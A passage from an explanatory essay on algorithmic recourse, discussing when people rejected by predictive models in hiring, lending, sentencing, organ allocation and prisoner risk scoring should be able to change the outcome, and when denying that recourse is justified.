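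In hiring, changing the model doesn't create more vacancies. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing which rejected applicants to advise and what score each should aim for. Individual targets can make the advice more reliable but require more effort. A common target tends to be the better trade-off when moderate reliability is enough. An employer might find it hard to explain why two applicants for the same job received different targets.

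The last option is to stop using the model. How much accuracy this loses depends on what replaces the model, and the loss may be small. Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignored their sentencing score, so abandoning it would probably change few sentences. Abandoning the UK's liver score could lead to more deaths if its replacement were worse at identifying who will die soon.

### When a lack of recourse is justified

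Some systems should leave certain people without recourse. Kothari and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a fixed prediction stops someone from getting abusive material past a filter with superficial changes. Similarly, a hospital can refuse a treatment that would harm the patient, even if she wants it.

Lending and hiring are different because people need access to them to live ordinary lives. Kothari and colleagues argue that society should protect this access even if doing so has drawbacks, and that in lending it may have none. People without recourse never get the chance to show they would have repaid, so the lender can't know whether excluding them makes its decisions more accurate.

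Public safety can justify keeping a prisoner in a high-risk category, but only while good evidence supports the prediction. He should still be able to correct errors in his record and have the category reviewed at set intervals.

An organisation in any domain that justifies leaving people without recourse on grounds of accuracy should first show that no equally accurate model would leave fewer people without it. On the HELOC dataset, a lender using the random forest couldn't show this, because XGBoost ranked applicants about as well and left a smaller share of its refused applicants without recourse.
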